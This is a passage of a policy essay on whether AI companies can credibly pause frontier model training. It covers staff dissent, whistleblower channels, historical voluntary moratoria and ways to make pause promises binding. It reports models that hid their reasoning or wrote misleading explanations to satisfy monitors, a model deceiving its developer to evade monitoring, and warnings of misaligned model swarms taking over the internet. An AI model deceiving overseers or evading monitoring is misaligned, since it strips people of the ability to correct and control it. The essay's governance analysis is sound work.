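The accidents therefore explain the halts much better than the letter does. The letter may still have made the halts easier to announce. Managers who remembered 2023 could now see that hundreds of their employees, including many of the most senior, accepted that a slowdown might be necessary. Fortune noted that OpenAI's word for its halt, "pacing", echoed the letter.

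### What employees feared in November

By late November the argument inside the companies had moved on to whether to release or train the next models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She had more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, which is a lot for a news story, but we can't infer from it what share of the staff agreed.

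The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

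OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. This was probably the delay that Amodei announced six days later. If so, Anthropic had decided on it before the article appeared. Worried employees may have influenced that decision, but neither company has said so.

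One option under debate was to keep the best models for internal use. If employees object only to a model's release, the developer could still use it internally, which would not slow work on its successor. Employees who want to slow that work also have to object to training or internal use.

### What resignations have achieved

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. He said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", according to Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024). Sutskever, the team's other leader, had left the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work (Fortune, 2024). According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, technology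 companies often dissolve a team after its employees speak out, then announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI also dissolved its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 got more support from inside. He had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and six weeks later he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks also backed Coxon. Hubinger and Marks did not resign with him, and neither company is known to have paused anything because he left. OpenAI's next halt, later that month, followed another incident with a model.

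A researcher who leaves loses access to the models and any say in what happens to them, and if the most worried people leave first, those who remain will be less inclined to object. Departures can also create competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Sutskever started another AI company after he left. But Steven Adler, who announced his departure from OpenAI in January 2025, later cofounded Guidelight AI Standards, one of the two nonprofits that supported "Pacing the Frontier". Cofounding it may have done more for a coordinated pause than his resignation did.

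### Reporting channels and the law

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In the open letter of June 2024, 13 people asked companies to give up such agreements, allow open criticism, set up anonymous reporting and promise not to retaliate, according to Engadget.

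Anthropic has since promised much of this in its February 2026 policy. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously and choose someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer to receive the report. If a report about a serious safety risk proves correct, the company must promptly tell the board. It also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement terms to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Most staff can read the full risk reports, so they can tell if the public version leaves out something important.

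These rules are good for exposing a broken promise, but Anthropic's policy now requires a pause only in unusual circumstances, so an employee who thinks a training run is too dangerous may have no violation to report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally decide whether the run goes ahead.

OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns, and its safety framework lets staff report suspected violations. That framework still contains a promise to halt, so an employee there would have a clearer rule to cite, but OpenAI's leaders would decide whether the company had broken the promise.

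Outside investigators give employees another way to raise concerns. When METR began examining the July incidents at Anthropic, the company announced that it had agreed to let employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially ran for only eight weeks and covered incidents that had already happened.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities. It mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so many engineers who train models may fall outside it. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The law obliges these developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an employee could tell the state's attorney general if a developer broke a promise to pause. The attorney general could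 seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not provide for an order to stop training. The European Union has also opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of its AI Act.

None of these channels lets an employee stop a training run, but OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts lets the on-call safety, security and research teams do so without first persuading an executive. The rule applies to a suspected breach in progress, not to a researcher's judgement that the next model would be too dangerous to train.

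To force a pause, employees would probably have to refuse to do the work. They might not need anything like the 90 percent who signed in 2023, because a few dozen specialists could seriously delay a pretraining run if they were hard to replace. But they would have to act together, and the company could reassign other researchers or rely more on AI. They would also have to believe that rivals' staff would do the same, or that a delay at their own company was worthwhile even if nobody followed.

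## Have voluntary halts in other fields survived competition?

Voluntary halts have survived competition in other fields, but the ones that held were short and cost the participants little money. Biologists paused some genetic engineering for seven months in 1974 and 1975, and flu researchers paused dangerous bird-flu experiments for a year from January 2012. A norm against creating gene-edited babies had stood for nearly three years when a Chinese scientist revealed he had broken it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, until the Soviet Union started again.

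| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 bird flu | Gene-edited babies | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Molecular biologists worldwide, at the request of 11 Americans | 39 flu researchers | Scientists in general, though nobody signed up individually | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union |
| What they stopped | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Making the virus spread more easily between mammals | Clinical use of heritable editing | All test explosions |
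| What a cheat could gain | Scientific credit, perhaps patents | Scientific credit | Fame, perhaps business | Better weapons |
| How others would notice | Publication or gossip | Publication, gossip or funders' checks | Only if someone involved talked | Easily for large explosions in the air, doubtfully for small ones underground |
| How long it lasted | 7 months | 1 year | Nearly 3 years until the breach came out | 2 years and 10 months |
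| What ended it | A vote, with rules the next day | The researchers, once some countries had rules | One scientist broke it, but the norm outlived him | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. The first type would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself. Biologists usually grew such molecules in *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so they feared an escaped strain could spread.

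The request left most research in the field unrestricted. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) reports that Berg's group kept the list of restricted experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The group also planned an international meeting for early 1975, so scientists knew roughly when to expect a review of the halt.

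Everyone seems to have complied with the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) says so. Berg and Singer helped to run the process, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Nobody enforced the moratorium, so these accounts show only that no breach came to light. But anyone who broke it would have had trouble benefiting, because biologists earned credit by publishing their methods for others to check, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of the work and could have withheld its money.

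About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how James Watson, who had signed the original request, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson and another signatory, Stanley Cohen. The next day, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

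The financial stakes were still small. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. But Paul Berg had already lost some scientific credit by pausing alone. In 1971, after a colleague objected, his Stanford laboratory put off an experiment that would have inserted genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts what followed. Janet Mertz, the student who had planned the experiment, helped discover an easy way of splicing DNA but gave up cloning because of the dangers. Cohen and Herbert Boyer then used the method on safer material and became the legal inventors of gene cloning. Another of Berg's students collaborated with them on a crucial experiment, which upset Berg, who learned of it only afterwards.

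Berg's case resembles the scenario in the replaceability argument, since his careful laboratory stopped and others took the lead. But his rivals did not do the experiment he had feared, so he lost credit without his pause making the world more dangerous.

Cohen and Boyer both signed the 1974 request for a moratorium. That November, while the moratorium was in effect, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. The application broke no promise, but competition for commercial rights continued while some of the experiments were on hold.

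The NIH rules came under more strain once researchers were competing to make a product. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were trying to clone the insulin gene, used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, they kept working with the resulting clones for a time, then destroyed them. The breach became known through rumours and a reporter's call. An observer in Boyer's laboratory around that time wrote that among the young scientists racing for insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

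### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. By late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for humans. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause after a public outcry. The pause, announced in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), covered research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets.

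The two leading teams had already submitted their main results to journals, so they had less to lose from a halt than a laboratory trying to catch up. They also had reason to comply, because the same American institute funded both teams' experiments and a government advisory board was deciding whether to recommend that the journals publish their papers in full. A laboratory that secretly carried on would have struggled to publish its results without revealing when it had done the work.

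The 60 days passed without agreement on how the research should proceed, and the scientists extended the pause. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that enough governments had now examined the risks. Those governments disagreed about how secure the laboratories needed to be. Dutch advisers still thought a reinforced level 3 laboratory was adequate, while Canada required level 4, the strictest.

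In January 2013, forty researchers declared their pause on H5N1 flu research over. They said nobody should restart in a country that had not yet decided its conditions for the work, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. This ruled out work in the United States and, for the moment, Japan. Kawaoka depended on American government money and had to wait. WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) reported that Fouchier had other funds and expected to restart within weeks. Grady (2013), in *Research to Resume on Modified, Deadlier Bird Flu*, quotes him asking, "If this was the Netherlands, would the U.S. wait?" The American funding rules came out four weeks later.

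Fouchier had a fair point, because a halt that lasts until the slowest government is ready gives that government a veto over when everyone else can restart. But once researchers could restart country by country, a laboratory's country and funding determined how long it had to wait while others resumed work.

In October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It intended the halt to last until it had a new policy, and the health department adopted its version in December 2017. The halt lasted about three times as long as the scientists' own pause, and the scientists had no vote on when it ended. It did not cover privately funded work, and neither do the later American policies that Epstein reviews.

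### Gene-edited babies, 2015 to 2018

Heritable, or germline, editing makes genetic changes that a child can pass on to its own children. The American, British and Chinese academies of sciences co-hosted an international summit on gene editing in December 2015. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* quotes the summit's conclusion that clinical use would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus". The statement had no end date and appointed no one to decide when society had reached a consensus.

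*Trust in Science* compares this debate with the one in the 1970s because both went from informal discussions to a published call for restraint and then a conference. But the Asilomar recommendations became conditions of NIH funding almost at once, while scientists had to interpret and observe the 2015 norm largely on their own.

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked in secret with two embryologists. Publication had helped hold biologists to their pause in 1974, but it was no safeguard here because the children were born before other scientists could object. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* reports that experts immediately rejected his medical justification, since there were already ways to keep a father from infecting his child.

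A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, according to *Human genome editing*. The voluntary norm against heritable genome editing carried no penalty of its own. *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of "Othering"* criticises the norm for depending on scientists' good faith without any binding international framework.

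The norm survived He Jiankui's breach. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organisers of the 2018 summit still thought clinical trials too risky, though they also wanted to start defining a path towards them. Several prominent scientists responded by calling for an explicit moratorium. Most researchers had little reason to copy He, because his experiment did not put their own work at a disadvantage. An AI company that secretly trained a better model could take its rivals' customers, so one breach would give the others much more reason to follow.

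### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The three nuclear powers stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The arrangement was informal, and each side gave up the chance to improve its weapons. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) describes it as fragile from the start, with the nuclear weapons establishments pushing hard to resume testing.

Negotiators struggled to agree on how to detect cheating. A large explosion in the atmosphere is hard to hide, but small underground tests were harder to detect, so the West wanted on-site inspections. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle in 1957 but refused to say how many. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government feared that inspectors would discover how greatly it had exaggerated its stock of deliverable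 weapons. AI developers have a milder version of this problem, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for redacting much of METR's assessment.

On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a large series of nuclear tests. By the end of October, it had tested two bombs with estimated yields of about thirty and fifty megatons. President Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, but the main American series in the Pacific didn't begin until the following year. The Soviet Union had presumably prepared much of its series during the halt. It therefore gained a lead of months even though the United States responded promptly, and the prospect of American retaliation had not been enough to keep the halt going.

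The United States, like the Soviet Union, was having second thoughts about the moratorium on nuclear testing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the question of resuming tests dominated arms control discussions at the start of Kennedy's presidency. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides.

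Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* explains that the new tests spread radioactive fallout and that public alarm helped force negotiations. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but still allowed them underground. The three governments avoided the quarrel over inspections by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The treaty dealt with most of the fallout but let the governments keep improving their weapons. A similar bargain for AI might restrict public releases, which are fairly easy to check, but not internal development.

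### Companies in direct competition

The best precedent for an AI pause would be a group of rival companies that all stopped profitable work because it was dangerous, without a law forcing them to. None of these four cases fits that description, and the histories that writers on AI usually cite don't include a good example either.

The closest example is biotechnology companies' compliance with the NIH rules. The rules did not bind private companies, but Grace reports that the companies apparently always followed them, and more rigorously than most academic laboratories did. They had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. This is encouraging evidence about safety rules, but a company that complied could still develop its product. Boyer's company, Genentech, avoided the strictest requirements for the insulin gene by building an artificial version, which the rules did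 not cover in the same way.

Grace also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that competition and commercial pressure would make a consensus like Asilomar's harder to reach today. The partial training halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 may be better evidence about commercial rivals than any of these older cases, though neither company was counting on the other to stop too.

### What went with survival

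Four cases are too few to separate one cause from another, especially since the two halts that held were so alike. Both involved small research communities whose leading members knew one another. The bird-flu group even crossed political divides, and a researcher from Harbin in China signed *Transmission Studies Resume For Avian Flu*, the letter by Fouchier, Garcia-Sastre and colleagues that ended the pause. But small numbers can't be enough, since the nuclear moratorium had only three parties and did not hold.

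Funders and journals probably mattered more, because they controlled the money and recognition that a cheating biologist would have wanted, though they never had to use that power in 1974. Low immediate profit also seems important, since some of the same biologists respected the rules much less once they were racing to make insulin. The nuclear halt is a partial exception, because it lasted longer than either scientific pause despite enormous military stakes.

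A fixed end date may have made it easier for flu researchers to sign up, but it can't explain why they kept their pause going for ten months after that date. The prospect of rules seems a better explanation. The 1974 moratorium led straight to interim rules, and the flu researchers restarted in countries where governments had settled their conditions. The nuclear powers were still far from a treaty when their halt collapsed. People may be more willing to halt, even at a disadvantage, if they can see what will replace the halt.

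A halt is attractive to whoever is ahead, as long as everyone else stops too. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their most important experiments before they stopped, and Cohen and Boyer had done theirs before they signed the 1974 request. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a related lesson that Boudreaux draws from the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. A plan that locks in one country's technological advantage will not look fair to its rivals. An AI pause proposed by the company with the best model would have the same problem.

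### How writers on AI have used these cases

Writers who want AI developers to be more careful often cite Asilomar. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) calls its measures effective and notes that scientists universally observed the moratorium. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses it to argue that caution need not sacrifice progress, pointing to decades of research "without a single documented public health incident".

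The good safety record is weak evidence that the precautions worked. Berg and Singer write that the overwhelming assessment in 1995 was that the scientists who had thought the experiments posed no risk were right. If so, there might have been no disaster even without a moratorium. Fredrickson thinks people should judge the conference without considering the later absence of accidents, because nobody in 1975 could have known about it. Asilomar does support the narrower claim that researchers can stop for a few months over an uncertain danger without ruining their field.

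Grace is more cautious and treats the case as a single data point. She thinks AI poses a more novel danger than recombinant DNA did, and that the call for caution had more support from the field's leading scientists in 1974 than similar calls had in AI when she wrote. That second difference has narrowed, since several heads of AI companies now warn about the dangers.

Much more money is at stake today than in 1974, when a seven-month halt delayed some papers. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AI developers also have no common funder that could cut them off, and they don't need a journal's approval to use or sell a model.

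The dangerous part of AI development is also harder to separate from the valuable part. Biologists could avoid tumour viruses and clone frog genes instead, and they still learned a great deal. An AI developer can remove bad training tasks or filter harmful requests, but the general ability that makes a model dangerous is often what customers pay for.

Scientists in the 1970s closely resembled AI developers in one respect. Grace reports that they tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, whose objection had led Berg to stop in 1971, admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

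## What could make a promise to pause binding?

The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 depended on funders and journals that could have punished anyone who cheated. AI developers don't depend on any equivalent body, so somebody would have to create one. By December 2026, Anthropic had given outside evaluators access, six companies had signed an accord at the White House, and laws in California and Europe covered some safety promises, but none of these measures is known to have stopped a training run.

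### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting a team of embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and gave METR as an example. The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge the training process as well as finished models. According to Amodei, they had started work by the end of November.

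If the company had promised to pause, its evaluators could read test results as they came in, announce that a model had met the condition for pausing, and check the training logs to confirm that the run had stopped. Outsiders would then know whether the condition had been met and whether the run had really stopped, the second and third of the five tests. Rivals would also find out about cheating sooner. But evaluators can't stop a run themselves, and the company could still rewrite its promise.

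Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in the company. If they earn a fifth of that, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

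In November, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report while it still depended on Anthropic for access, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. Karpf's stronger point, which he takes from the writer SE Gyges, is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A fixed contract would help, as would a levy on all developers to pay for evaluators. Evaluators also need the right to publish whether the condition for pausing has been met and whether the run has stopped. The company should not be able to redact either fact, since neither would help a rival build anything.

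### Promises that wait for rivals

A developer that fears stopping alone could sign a promise that takes effect only once named rivals have signed it too. Each company would leave its signature with a neutral party, which would announce when the last one arrived. From then on, every signatory would have to pause when the promise's conditions for pausing were met. If one of them resumed early, the penalty would be that the others could resume as well.

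A company would give up almost nothing by signing first, since it would not have to pause until the rest had signed. The arrangement would also test the leaders who say they would pause if everyone else did, by showing whether they would commit to it.

A single holdout can block an agreement that requires everyone to join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Several, including the United States and China, have not, so it is still not in force. An AI agreement could instead take effect when any four of the five leading American developers had signed, but the fifth would then gain from staying out.

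American antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. It forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. Courts could object to a pact not to train larger models on the same grounds. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and thinks they need government support.

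There are several ways round this:

- Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or order a halt itself, in which case the companies would not need to agree on anything.
- The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies in 2020.
- The companies could agree on a safety standard, and each could stop if it failed to meet it. Courts are usually more tolerant of common standards than of limits on output.
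- They could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue.

Each company could also publish its own matching promise without consulting the others. This is probably the quickest option, though regulators have sometimes treated a public invitation to hold back as attempted collusion.

### Money at stake

A developer could also put down a deposit, as the Philippine smokers did. It would transfer money to a trustee and name an auditor, and the trustee would give the money away if the auditor found that the company had kept training during a pause. If the trustee had to follow the original terms even after the company rewrote its safety framework, the company could not escape the penalty by changing the terms at the last minute. No frontier developer is known to have tried this.

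The deposit has to be large. If continuing is worth *G* to the company and the auditor would catch a breach with probability *q*, the deposit *F* deters the company only if

*qF* > *G*.

In the earlier illustrations, a six-week pause cost about $5 billion. If a developer that broke its promise had a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it, which Anthropic could afford. If a year-long pause cost ten times as much, the deposit would have to exceed $100 billion. That is nearly half of what Anthropic had after its share sale, and its suppliers are counting on that money.

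American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract clause that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it, so a gift held in trust would be safer than a fine written into a contract. If the money went to rivals that had kept their own promises, they would watch very closely, but they would also have a reason to allege breaches that never happened. Many small charities, as Schelling recommended, would be harder to buy off but less likely to notice a breach.

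### A body that can stop a run

An outside body with power over training would take the decision away from the people tempted to break the promise, as independent central banks do with interest rates. The developer would notify this body before a large run and send it test results at agreed points. If the run needs the body's approval to continue, the developer has to produce good evidence quickly, but if the run can continue while the body is undecided, the developer gains by disclosing little.

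The US government has shown that it can take models off the market, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. Its regular review of models before release is much weaker because it is voluntary. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order placing requirements on developers on his first day back in office, and restored only a voluntary review 17 months later, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Senate negotiators have since drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

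Such a body could make mistakes, or learn too little to act. The government could also use it against a company it dislikes, which is a plausible worry for Anthropic, given how Trump and his allies talk about Amodei. A private body set up by contract would avoid that danger, but only while the company kept to the contract.

### Watching the computers

Large pretraining runs keep many thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so they are hard to hide from anyone with meters in the data centre. The developer would declare its chips and planned runs, and an auditor would check these against records of electricity use and network traffic. Chips could also save occasional fingerprints of a model's weights, which an inspector could check by repeating a small part of the training.

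If 100,000 chips each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. California's law on frontier AI begins to apply at that size. A developer that hid the run on a twentieth of those chips would need about 19 months, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

This would make a halt like Anthropic's delay in November fairly easy to verify, at least once the auditor knew when the run had been due. A halt to reinforcement learning, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer, is harder to verify because much of that training consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like a model serving customers. Smaller experiments would be even harder to pick out. Cloud companies could do some of the monitoring, but several of them train rival models.

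### What existing law adds

| Law | What it adds to a promise | Penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not mislead the public about it | Up to $1 million per violation | A developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable | Under the Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is more | Companies set their own criteria, and the Act may not reach models used only in-house |
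| US consumer law | Companies must not deceive customers about their practices | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | The government has to want to bring a case |
| US securities law | Companies must not mislead investors about important facts | Damages and fines | An honest change of mind is not fraud |

SB 53 matters most for OpenAI, Meta and xAI, since it gives legal force to the halt clauses in their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. It adds that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the fine alone would not deter Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

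The law may also discourage developers from promising to pause, because a developer that never makes the promise can't break it. A developer that regrets its promise can remove it and explain why afterwards. Developers have begun to write separate documents about their legal duties, as OpenAI did in May, so it may matter a great deal which document contains the promise.

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. The Carnegie report recommends that California make sure the government hears enough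 about serious incidents.

Europe's penalty is closer to the right size. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, roughly two-fifths of what a six-week pause might cost. However, the promise in the code has the same weakness as xAI's very similarly worded framework, which is that each company decides for itself what is "acceptable". Meta declined to sign the code.

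False statements are a separate matter from broken promises, and SB 53 excuses those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's August statement about the speed of its research would therefore be hard to punish, even though METR thought it understated the acceleration. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could use its existing powers far more aggressively against AI companies. Large penalties are possible, since the commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order, but that case took years.

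Shareholders are unlikely to enforce a pause, because they lose nothing when a company breaks its promise and earns more as a result, at least until there is an accident. OpenAI has no public shareholders yet, and Altman said in September that it would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

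### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to artificial intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed, as did Nvidia, which makes most of the chips they use. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

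1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

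The accord's structure is sensible, and it covers training, which many earlier promises did not. But it has no capability threshold and no duty to stop. A board might respond to a problem by ordering a halt, or it might order a better filter. The auditor reports to the company's own board, so outsiders may never learn what it found. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but that overstates what it requires, since a periodic audit could satisfy it.

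The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. The accord might have some indirect legal force, since a company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them could face a claim that it deceived customers or investors.

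The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. They could use those meetings to negotiate a joint pause, though a president's informal approval would not protect them from antitrust law.

### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei asked for a law instead. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his reason, which is that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. His five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, are:

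1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block releases, internal use and training, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions.
3. Every frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators.
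4. A speed limit prevents AI from taking over the whole job of improving itself, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors.
5. The law slows the growth of AI abilities across the industry.

*AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), gives more detail on the last two principles. The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, and the law would block the training or deployment of models that crossed capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. The fifth principle is very close to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every frontier developer. This would address Anthropic's main objection to pausing, because no American rival could take the lead by continuing. The fourth principle would also matter soon. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin,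 2026) reports that, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

The law's effect would depend on its thresholds. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that a confidential Anthropic proposal, leaked in October, would have blocked models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach did far less damage than that. Amodei warned in September that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned models might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, so regulators would have to act on what a model could do, before it did damage.

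He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the Senate draft would override state AI laws. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and adds that liability is vital but not enough on its own. A company that had broken its promise to pause would find it harder to argue in court that it had been careful.

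OpenAI also wants federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the company's June blueprint, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Lotz reports that in November OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards alongside their moving limit on how intelligent AI may become. Such a limit needs a measure of intelligence, and Parekh mentions that OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which normally means how poorly a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone would miss much of that improvement.

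Karpf argues more broadly that AI companies should not design their own regulation. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that his proposals all help Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require. He expects Amodei to revise them if they get in the company's way. This was a fair criticism of the September plan, which relied on voluntary steps and coordination within the industry. It fits the November principles less well, because a government able to block training could block Anthropic's. The leaked thresholds are still a reason to keep Karpf's warning in mind, and someone other than the companies should choose the numbers.

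Such a law may not pass soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate.

### China

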